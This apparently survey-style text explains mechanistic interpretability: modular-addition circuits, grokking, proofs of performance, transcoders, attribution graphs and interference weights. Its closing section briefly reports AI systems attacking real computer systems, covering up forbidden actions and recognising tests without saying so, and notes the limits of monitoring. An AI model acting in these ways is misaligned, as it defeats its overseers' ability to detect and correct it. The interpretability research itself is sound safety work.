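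Token tables also suit some layers better than others. GPT-4o found patterns in 60–96% of heads in the middle and upper layers but in only 20–60% of those in the early and last layers. Early heads may work with information that has no single-token equivalent, such as position or grammar. Deeper in the model, a head reads a vector that many layers have changed, and the effective embedding only approximates that vector. Replacing the keys of head 10.7 with effective embeddings lowered its attention to the important tokens by a median of 0.09, compared with an average attention of 0.21.

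A single label can also be too coarse. Elhelo and Geva found that 38% of the heads they could label in GPT-2 xl had functions from more than one of their four categories, compared with only 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits name mover 9.9 into several directions with different roles, including one that responds to the start of a sequence and one that picks out prominent names. Conversely, a single function can be spread over several heads. Finding such a function requires dividing the weights without regard to the boundaries between heads, which a later section describes.

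## Modular addition: reading an algorithm in an MLP layer

The studies so far read attention heads and mostly left the MLP layers alone. In the simplest design, an MLP layer's nonlinear function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. With $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ for the matrices before and after it, the layer computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

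Path expansion works because applying a matrix to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each term and adding the results. This isn't true of ReLU. If one head adds 3 to a neuron's input and another adds −2, the neuron outputs 1, but applying ReLU to each contribution separately gives 3 and 0, which sum to 3. A head's effect on a neuron therefore depends on everything else in the residual stream, and no fixed table can describe it. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) also point out that the product of $k$ matrices of size $m$ by $m$ is a single matrix with $m^2$ entries, but with ReLUs between the matrices, all $km^2$ entries still matter.

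Transcoders, described in the next section, get around this by replacing the layer with a trained substitute. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) instead chose a model small enough to check their interpretation on every possible input.

### The task and the algorithm

The model adds two numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after division by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37. The input is three tokens, $a$, $b$ and "=", and the model gives its answer at the last one. It is a one-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads, 512 ReLU neurons and no normalisation. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

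They found that the model treats each number as a position on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and adds the angles:

1. The embedding turns $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and does the same for $b$. It does this for a few frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, where $k$ is a whole number.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle. Writing $\theta_a$ for $w_k a$ and $\theta_b$ for $w_k b$, they are 

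$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

$$\sin(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \sin\theta_a \cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

3. For each candidate answer $c$, the output weights combine the two results into

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

4. The logit of $c$ is a weighted sum of these cosines over the frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

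Only step 2 needs a nonlinearity, because it multiplies a function of $a$ by a function of $b$. In step 3, $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are fixed numbers for each $c$, so they can be entries in a weight matrix.

Take modulus 7, with $a = 3$ and $b = 5$. The sum is 8, so the answer should be 1. For $k = 1$, a step of one is a seventh of a turn. The cosine and sine are −0.90 and 0.43 for 3, and −0.22 and −0.97 for 5. Step 2 gives a cosine of 0.62 and a sine of 0.78, which is the point for 1 on the circle. With equal weights for the two frequencies, the candidates score as follows:

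| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| $k = 2$ | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

One frequency is enough to identify the right answer, but the neighbouring answers still score 0.62. Adding a second frequency increases the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. The extra frequencies matter much more modulo 113. At $k = 14$, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's score of 1. At $k = 35$, the same wrong answer scores −0.990.

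### The evidence

Nanda and colleagues found that removing the skip connection around the MLP layer left accuracy unchanged, so the model barely uses it. The logits are therefore approximately the neurons' outputs multiplied by $W_L = W_U W_{\text{out}}$. Because no nonlinearity comes after the neurons, $W_L$ is as readable as an OV table.

To look for waves, they applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of 113 numbers as a constant plus a sine and a cosine at each of 56 frequencies. Their four lines of evidence combine weights and activations:

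| Evidence | From the weights | From running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic structure | Only 6 of the 56 frequencies are strong in the embedding. Later parts use five: $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | Attention weights, neurons and logits rise and fall periodically with $a$ and $b$ |
| The output step | Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce $W_L$ with an error below 0.55% of its norm | Along these directions, the neurons' outputs match the sine or cosine of $w_k(a+b)$, with 93–98% of the variance explained |
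| Single neurons | Neurons grouped by frequency write to the logits only at that frequency | For 433 of the 512 neurons, products of sines and cosines at one frequency explain over 85% of the variance |
| Ablation | | Removing everything except the five frequencies from the logits cuts the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' outputs raises it to 5.27 |

Guessing at random would give a loss of about 4.73, so the model does worse than chance without the ten directions. Deleting the other frequencies improves the model, which means that whatever the explanation leaves out was slightly harming it.

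The weights also show how attention helps with the multiplication. The query always comes from "=", so each head's attention scores are a fixed list with one number per token. A single wave explains 92–99% of the variance in each list. In two of the heads, the OV circuit carries mainly the same frequency as the scores. Their attention weights depend on both $a$ and $b$, and multiplying these weights by values that contain $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ produces the required products for $k = 35$ and $k = 52$. The other two heads have nearly opposite attention patterns and almost the same output, so together they just amplify the embeddings.

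For the remaining three frequencies, the products have to come from the MLP layer. Nanda and colleagues ran the layer on the inputs and showed that its neurons contain these products, but they did not derive this from $W_{\text{in}}$. They had read the weights on both sides of the nonlinearity, but relied on observation for the step across it.

### Why sines and cosines?

Tokens have fixed coordinates, which makes token tables readable, as an earlier section noted. Here, however, the table for individual numbers looks like noise until it is rewritten in terms of waves. Waves suit this task because adding a constant to $a$ shifts a wave without changing its frequency, so the model can handle each frequency separately. The researchers still had to think of this basis, and for most tasks nobody knows in advance which basis would work.

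*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) examines why training finds solutions built from waves. It notes that earlier theory often assumed a Fourier basis from the start. It instead uses the statistics of the training data to work out which terms dominate the first weight updates, using a two-layer network and some deliberately wrong labels. In this setting, the data themselves favour particular frequencies.

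### What happens before the model generalises

Early in training, the model learned every training pair but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, or epochs, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose abruptly to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

Knowing the final algorithm let Nanda and colleagues look for it at earlier stages. They measured the loss with only the five frequencies left in the logits, and the loss on training pairs with those frequencies removed. Training had three phases:

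- Up to epoch 1,400, the model memorised the training pairs and made no use of the five frequencies.
- From 1,400 to 9,400, the circuit formed. Removing the five frequencies did more and more damage, although accuracy on unseen pairs hardly moved.
- From 9,400 to 14,000, the memorised solution faded, and only now did the test loss drop sharply.

The apparent jump was therefore mostly the end of a gradual process. Weight decay, a training rule that shrinks all weights a little at each step, probably drove this process by favouring the solution that needs smaller weights. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the models never grokked. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a similar account, in which weight decay first removes leftover noise and then sharpens the frequencies.

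These measures can't yet give early warning, because computing them requires the finished circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the end of training and then apply them to earlier points in training.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar models on addition modulo 59 and found a second algorithm. A model with ordinary attention learned the algorithm described above, which they called the clock. In another model, they fixed the attention weights so that the heads could only add the two embeddings, not multiply them. This model also reached 100% accuracy, using the second algorithm, which they called the pizza.

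The pizza algorithm starts from the same circles but takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions:

$$\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The MLP layer only has to work out which line the midpoint is closest to, as if choosing a pair of opposite pizza slices. Absolute values are enough for this, and ReLU neurons compute them easily. The logits become

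$$\Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is a weakness because it lowers the right answer's score. In the modulus 7 example with $k = 1$, that score falls from 1 to 0.62 for 3 and 5, and to 0.22 for 1 and 4, which lie almost opposite each other on the circle. Using several circles helps, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embedding, accuracy was 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%.

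"The Clock and the Pizza" distinguishes the two algorithms by comparing how the logits respond to small changes in each of the two embeddings. Averaging the embeddings treats both alike, whereas multiplying them generally doesn't. The two responses were 99% similar in the model with fixed attention and 33% similar in the ordinary one. When the logit formulas were tested on the fixed-attention model, one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula 75%.

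This weakens one of the four lines of evidence above. Both algorithms use circular embeddings with a few frequencies, so finding waves in $W_E$ is not enough to tell which one a model uses. By Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, only 34% of their one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and only 6–12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain the algorithms those models used.

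The clock and the pizza differ in detail, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that at a more abstract level both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. When the modulus is 59, for example, a group of neurons with frequency 15 favours roughly every fourth candidate answer. Other groups favour candidates at different spacings, and the right answer is the one that all the groups favour.

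### From a reading to a proof

A stricter check on a reading is the kind of proof mentioned earlier, which bounds a model's performance over all inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* tried such proofs on 151 attention-only models that output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. There are about 17 million such inputs, few enough to check them all and compare. For anything the explanation doesn't cover, a proof has to assume the worst case. The average results were:

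| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Treat the direct path, QK circuit and OV circuit separately | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also use what each circuit does | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The shortest of these proofs uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the attended integer. The strongest direction in the QK table is about 620 times as strong as the next, but the proof must still assume that the small remainders all combine in the most harmful way. Proofs of this kind gave better guarantees for models whose QK tables were closer to the simple description, so a guarantee can serve as a measure of faithfulness. Small errors can also multiply from one matrix to the next. When the researchers simplified each factor of the QK table separately, the worst-case error grew so large that the guarantee became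 worthless.

None of those models had an MLP layer. Yip and colleagues took on the harder case with the pizza model, where earlier work had established what the MLP layer does only by running it on all inputs. They found a pattern in the weights. Each neuron responds mainly to one frequency, with its own phase $\phi$, and writes a wave with phase $2\phi$ to the logits. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

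$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\Big[\cos\big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\big)\Big]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle under the curve, which explains how a layer of ReLUs can turn the half-angle of the midpoint into the full angle of the sum.

The approximation is off by 3–5% when measured on every input. From the weights alone, Yip and colleagues could prove only that the error is below 48–70%, depending on the frequency. These bounds hold for all inputs, and computing them takes a number of steps proportional to the number of weights. They are loose partly because errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel, which the proof can't account for.

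They also corrected the pizza account. The clock formula explained 98% of the variance in their model's full logits, compared with 86% for the pizza formula. Most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency, and this second response boosts the right answer when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles at related frequencies but thought they contributed little to the final predictions.

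According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), proofs now exist for modular addition and for more general group operations, and more detailed explanations again gave better guarantees. The main obstacle to extending the proofs to larger models is that people have had to write each one by hand.

### Addition in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from general training text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models on sums of two numbers below 100. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

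The residual stream at each number has a part that grows roughly linearly with the number, and circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a helix. Describing it takes nine values, one for the line and two for each circle. When they patched this nine-value description into GPT-J's runs on a different sum, the right answer's logit rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the full vector and 6.13 for a general-purpose compression to nine dimensions.

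Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the sum through GPT-J. A few heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a+b$, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. This resembles the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the multiplication that would produce the new helix. Their evidence comes from patching and fitted curves, so it is clearer about which quantities the model uses than about how it combines them.

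Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They describe a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern and slightly raise the logits of suitable answers. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron in Llama3-8B responds because the result lies between 150 and 180. Others respond to properties such as the first number being even. Together these neurons favour 158, though none determines the answer alone.

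About 200 neurons per layer were enough for most of Llama3-8B's performance, and Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of these to at least one pattern. Removing all neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on matching prompts from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match the prompt, brought accuracy close to zero. This is good evidence that the patterns matter, though the researchers chose the categories by eye.

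Much of this evidence fits both accounts. For example, a neuron that responds to even numbers can be described as a heuristic or as a wave of period 2. The accounts disagree about whether the neurons jointly compute a representation of the sum, as the patching results for the $a+b$ helix suggest, or only separately promote particular answers. Both could be true, and Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the clock may be one method among several. They found weaker evidence for it in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

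How a model splits numbers into tokens also affects whether it learns circular representations. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models learning addition from scratch develop these representations when numbers are spread over several tokens. Each output token is then a sum modulo 1,000, so the task itself contains modular addition. If every number is a single token, the model can solve the task in several ways, and whether circular representations appear depends on the optimiser.

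## Weights between learned features, and the interference among them

Most neurons in the modular addition model handled a single frequency. Neurons in language models are usually harder to describe because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers often explain this by superposition. If we traced an MLP layer neuron by neuron, we would be connecting units that we can't clearly describe.

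One remedy is to train a second network whose units are easier to interpret. Gould and colleagues did this when they used a sparse autoencoder on successor heads. But a sparse autoencoder leaves the MLP layer in place. A feature before the layer affects a feature after it through many neurons, so the strength of the connection changes from text to text. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of an early feature for Polish surnames. Patching might show that it activates a later feature in one sentence, but not whether it always does, or whether English surnames would also activate the later feature.

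### Replacing the MLP layer

Dunefsky and colleagues therefore replaced the MLP layer itself. A transcoder is a wider layer that learns to produce the same output as the original from the same input, while keeping only a few of its units active at once. These units are its features. For an input $x$, it computes

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

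and training minimises

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises differences from the original layer's output. The second penalises the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token.

Each feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which it writes to the residual stream. A feature $j$ in a later layer computes $e_j \cdot x$, and $x$ is a sum that includes $z_i d_i$. Leaving normalisation aside, feature $i$ therefore contributes

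$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The activation $z_i$ depends on the text, but the dot product is a virtual weight, which is the same for every text. If the two features are at different positions, attention head $h$ can carry information between them, and the fixed part becomes $e_j^\top W_{OV}^h\, d_i$. This is an entry in an OV table with features in place of tokens.

We can also multiply $e_j$ by the embedding matrix to see which tokens activate a feature directly. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all surname endings, mostly Polish.

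To check whether transcoder features are as interpretable as sparse autoencoder features, Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M and looked at the texts that most activated each feature, without knowing its kind. They found a clear pattern for 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features.

They also tried to work out what some features in GPT-2 small respond to without reading any text that activates them. For one feature in layer 8, they measured which earlier features activated it on a hidden text, then used the weights to look up the tokens those features read. The current token seemed to be a semicolon, preceded by a year, a surname and, further back, an opening bracket. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)", and confirmed this by reading the texts. However, first-layer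 features often respond to single tokens, so knowing which ones are active reveals part of the hidden text. In most of these case studies, they therefore did not use that information either.

A transcoder can also shorten the description of a known circuit. GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year, and one MLP layer contributes much of this ability. A handful of transcoder features recovered most of the model's performance on this task, while matching them took many more neurons. The most important features respond to years in a certain range and raise the logits of the years that follow. However, one feature raised the logits of all years about equally and made the predictions worse, and even the complete transcoder did not perform as well as the original layer.

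### Describing features from their weights

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, automated this kind of reading with a method called WeightLens. It goes through the layers in order and does the following for each feature:

1. Multiply the encoder vector by the embedding matrix, and keep tokens whose scores are extreme outliers.
2. Find earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one, and add the tokens from their descriptions.
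3. Run the model on each candidate token, and discard the tokens that don't activate the feature.

Because of the third step, the method uses more than the weights, but it needs no collection of texts and no second language model to write the descriptions. It produced a confirmed description for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B.

A language model could generally use these descriptions to write new texts that activated the feature, at least as well as it could with descriptions based on activating texts. But these descriptions more often missed other texts that activated the feature. A list of tokens can correctly describe some of what activates a feature but omit the contexts that also activate it.

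Features in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama were the hardest to describe. For example, one feature in layer 12 of Gemma responds to things the text has already mentioned, which no list of tokens can express. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found this pattern by running the model and checking which earlier words the attention heads attended to. Other methods also did badly on the features that WeightLens couldn't describe, so the difficulty comes partly from the features themselves.

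### Why circuit tracing uses one graph per prompt

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders on a much larger scale, in an 18-layer research model and in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{k}$ holds the feature activations in layer $k$, the estimated MLP output in layer $l$ is

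$$\hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{k \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to l}\, a^{k}$$

A computation that the original model spreads over several layers can then appear as one step. The transcoders for Haiku had up to 30 million features. In the 18-layer model, replacing all the MLP layers with the largest transcoder preserved the top prediction on about half of the test prompts.

That is too inaccurate for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement separately for each prompt. They fix the attention weights and normalisation at their original values and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong. On that prompt, the corrected version produces exactly the same output as the original model. They then draw an attribution graph, in which the connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength

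$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum of all the direct routes from $s$ to $t$, including those through attention heads. The input to each feature is the sum of the connections leading into it. An algorithm then removes the less important features, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by only 20%.

One of their examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote D, A and G in the right places. Those letter features then activate features that promote "DAG" as a whole.

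The fixed weights between features would in principle describe every prompt at once. But Ameisen and colleagues found that these weights were often harder to interpret than the graphs because of interference weights. In Haiku, many virtual weights connect features that were never active together in millions of tokens of text. A graph leaves out most of these connections because only about a hundred features are active at each position, and a connection contributes nothing when $a_s$ is zero, however large its weight.

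They also tried to clean up the fixed weights by averaging each connection's contribution over many texts. Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that the averages can differ greatly from the original weights, so the result depends on the choice of texts. The fixed weights helped explain how the model adds small numbers, but most of the work relied on graphs that each hold for a single prompt.

Adding back the errors makes the replacement's output match the model's, but it doesn't guarantee that the two work in the same way. To test whether they do, Ameisen and colleagues strengthened or weakened features in the original model and checked whether other features changed as the graph predicted. Most did, with some deviations. Researchers at five organisations have since replicated and extended the method, as Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report on the website Neuronpedia.

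### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Because the graphs use fixed attention weights, they show what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. In the acronym example, "National" seems to have little effect, possibly because it mainly influences where the heads attend.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this missing part to the graphs. The idea is the same as for the two-layer model, where path expansion split an attention score into terms for pairs of components. If we write the stream at each position as a sum of features, leaving biases and errors aside, the score from position $i$ to position $j$ becomes

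$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{s,t} a_s\, a_t \; d_s^\top W_{QK}\, d_t$$

where $s$ runs over the features at the current position and $t$ over those at the attended position. With a hundred active features at each position, there are 10,000 terms, but a few large ones may account for most of the score.

In an induction head that copies tokens, the largest term should pair a query feature for "the current token is X" with a key feature for "the previous token was X". Elhage and colleagues found this match in their two-layer model, but researchers no longer have to identify the previous-token head first. An article on the Transformer Circuits Thread applies the same method to a head that responds to rhyme. At the end of "gleam", the head attends to the line break after "dream", whereas an ordinary induction head would attend there only if the current token were "dream". The feature pairs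 show that this head relies on features such as one for an "ea" sound at the end of a line. Olsson and colleagues had suspected this kind of abstract matching.

Researchers can also split the attention score without training a transcoder. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds small groups of directions in the query and key spaces of Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. Some groups represent a word's category, and others link items that belong together. The method then calculates how much each group contributes to the score.

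### From 2.9 million parameters to 331 million virtual weights

Until recently, researchers had little direct evidence about what interference weights do in a trained transformer. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies a one-layer model in which every virtual weight can be calculated. The model has a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads, 1,024 neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no biases or normalisation layers, so the matrices can be multiplied exactly.

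Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and added its remaining error back to the logits, so the expanded model gives the same output as the original. The expansion has six kinds of virtual weight. In the table below, $W_E$ also has a column for each of the 1,024 token positions, for a total of 5,120 columns.

| Connection | Product of matrices | Virtual weights |
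|---|---|---|
| Token to logit | $W_U W_E$ | 21.0 million |
| Token to feature | $W_{\text{enc}} W_E$ | 21.0 million |
| Feature to logit | $W_U W_{\text{dec}}$ | 16.8 million |
| Token to logit through a head | $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, for 4 heads | 83.9 million |
| Token to feature through a head | $W_{\text{enc}} W_{OV} W_E$, for 4 heads | 83.9 million |
| Token to token, for attention scores | $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$, for 4 heads | 104.9 million |

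There are about 331 million weights between learned features, over a hundred times the model's 2.9 million parameters. These weights can't vary independently, because every connection passes through a stream of only 256 dimensions. If training makes one connection stronger, it changes many others.

The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which appears in capitals in the titles of some academic papers. After "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest token-to-logit weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. On the other routes to the output, the attention heads most strongly promote "ely" and the MLP layer promotes "ATION". The model still predicts "E" because "E" scores fairly high on every route, while the wrong candidates score high on only one.

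### Measuring effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues evaluated each virtual weight for effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, and helpfulness is whether the change improves them.

To define effectiveness, let $a$ be the vector of amounts that a weight adds to each logit, and $p$ the model's probabilities for the next token. Then

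$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[a^\top F a\big], \qquad F = \text{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training text. The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the probabilities are to small changes in the logits. The formula estimates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight.

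The formula is simpler for a weight $w$ that leads to a single logit $j$. If $s$ is the activation of its source, such as 1 when a token is present and 0 otherwise, effectiveness is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big]$$

The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ is close to zero when the model gives token $j$ a very low probability. Suppose a weight of 1 leads to a token with a probability of 20%. When the source is present, its effect is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times 0.16$, or 0.08 nats. A weight of 2 leading to a token with a probability of 0.01% has an effect of about 0.0002 nats, which is 400 times smaller.

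Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when researchers remove the weight. A positive value means that the weight helps the model, and a negative value means that it does harm. For a weight leading to a logit, the change in loss at one position is

$$\log\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s w\,\mathbb{1}[\,j \text{ is the correct token}\,]$$

For the "utions" connection, the second term of this formula is always zero because "utions" never follows "IN". The weight is positive, so the first term is negative whenever "IN" is present. Removing the weight would therefore always lower the loss, but only slightly. The weight's effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN".

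### Why large weights can mislead

The size of a weight shows how much it adds to a logit or feature, but not whether the target is ever plausible when the source is present. When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped far down the list. The top two tokens were "T" and "E", and the others near the top were also plausible endings in capitals.

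A weight's size is sometimes a good guide to whether it helps the model. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights lead to the Chinese full stop and to the first bytes of common Chinese characters. These connections help the model, and sorting by effectiveness instead of size barely changes the list. But another feature responds to the ends of French words, and its largest weights lead to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves these weights further down the list, but some harmful connections remain among the helpful ones.

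A third feature shows that large weights can also cancel. It activates on line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive weights come from token positions. Attention supplies a nearly equal and opposite input from position, so the two almost cancel, and the large weights don't mean that the feature detects where a token is in the text. The most effective weights, which explain the feature better, are mostly negative and come from spaces and similar tokens. Attention detects that the text is code, and the negative weights keep the feature from activating on anything except the line break.

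Across the whole model, the most effective weights were helpful, and in each of the six groups the top weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Among the less effective weights, helpful and harmful ones were mixed. Training evidently corrects connections that do serious damage but leaves many slightly harmful ones in place.

### Why pruning didn't produce a readable model

If most virtual weights are interference, removing them should leave the useful connections. Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective:

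| Virtual weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | about 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | about 99 million | 0.01 nats |
| 85% | about 50 million | 0.07 nats |

The model's original loss was 3.38 nats, so even the last increase is modest, and removing weights by size did much worse. But 50 million connections are far too many to read, and about 17 times the number of parameters in the model. When the researchers kept only 1% of the virtual weights, roughly the original number of parameters, the model performed much worse.

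A better ranking might not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, though measurement noise would make about half of all useless weights look slightly helpful. When Turner and colleagues counted only weights whose effect they could distinguish from zero, tens of percent were still helpful, which amounts to tens of millions of connections in the full model.

The researchers estimate that 2.43% of the weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% provide 99%. The smaller set would still contain about 8 million connections, and finding it would require measuring the helpfulness of every weight, which takes a lot of computation even in this tiny model. The estimate adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

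Turner and colleagues think the problem is the choice of units. If words that begin a phrase tend to follow words that end one, a single connection between two grammatical categories might replace thousands of connections between tokens. Some of their transcoder features also mix several meanings, and the four attention heads probably do too. They conclude that identifying interference is necessary but not sufficient for reading a whole model.

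### Should researchers aim for a complete explanation?

Anthropic's interpretability team long hoped to explain neural networks completely by dividing them into understandable parts and describing how they interact. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now mainly pursues work that could improve AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, and other problems had become more urgent.

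Researchers may no longer be able to rely on a model's written reasoning to find out what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what led to such behaviour, even if they can't explain the rest of the model.

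Lindsey considers translating internal activity into text more tractable than fully explaining it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such method. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, not faithful explanation, so researchers have to confirm the findings by other means. Anthropic already uses such tools for monitoring, but Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

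A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had similarly moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is much more optimistic about understanding whole networks. Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 work that proposed superposition in InceptionV1, but now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that that work misread the evidence. In a version of InceptionV1 with a better architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of its neurons have one main role when positive and negative activations are counted separately, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained.

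According to Cammarata, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated meanings developed each meaning from the previous one. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". If this is typical, researchers can study the original neurons without a transcoder. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how one defines a single function and how much importance one gives to weak activations.

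Goodfire has also reported that most neuron activations hardly matter, since removing the weakest 92% in one type of language model increased the loss by only 2.9% (cited in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). testingthewaters also notes that mechanistic interpretability was meant to help predict harmful behaviour before it occurs. Average loss on ordinary text is weak evidence of which activations matter for that purpose, since an activation that seldom matters there could matter in an unusual situation.

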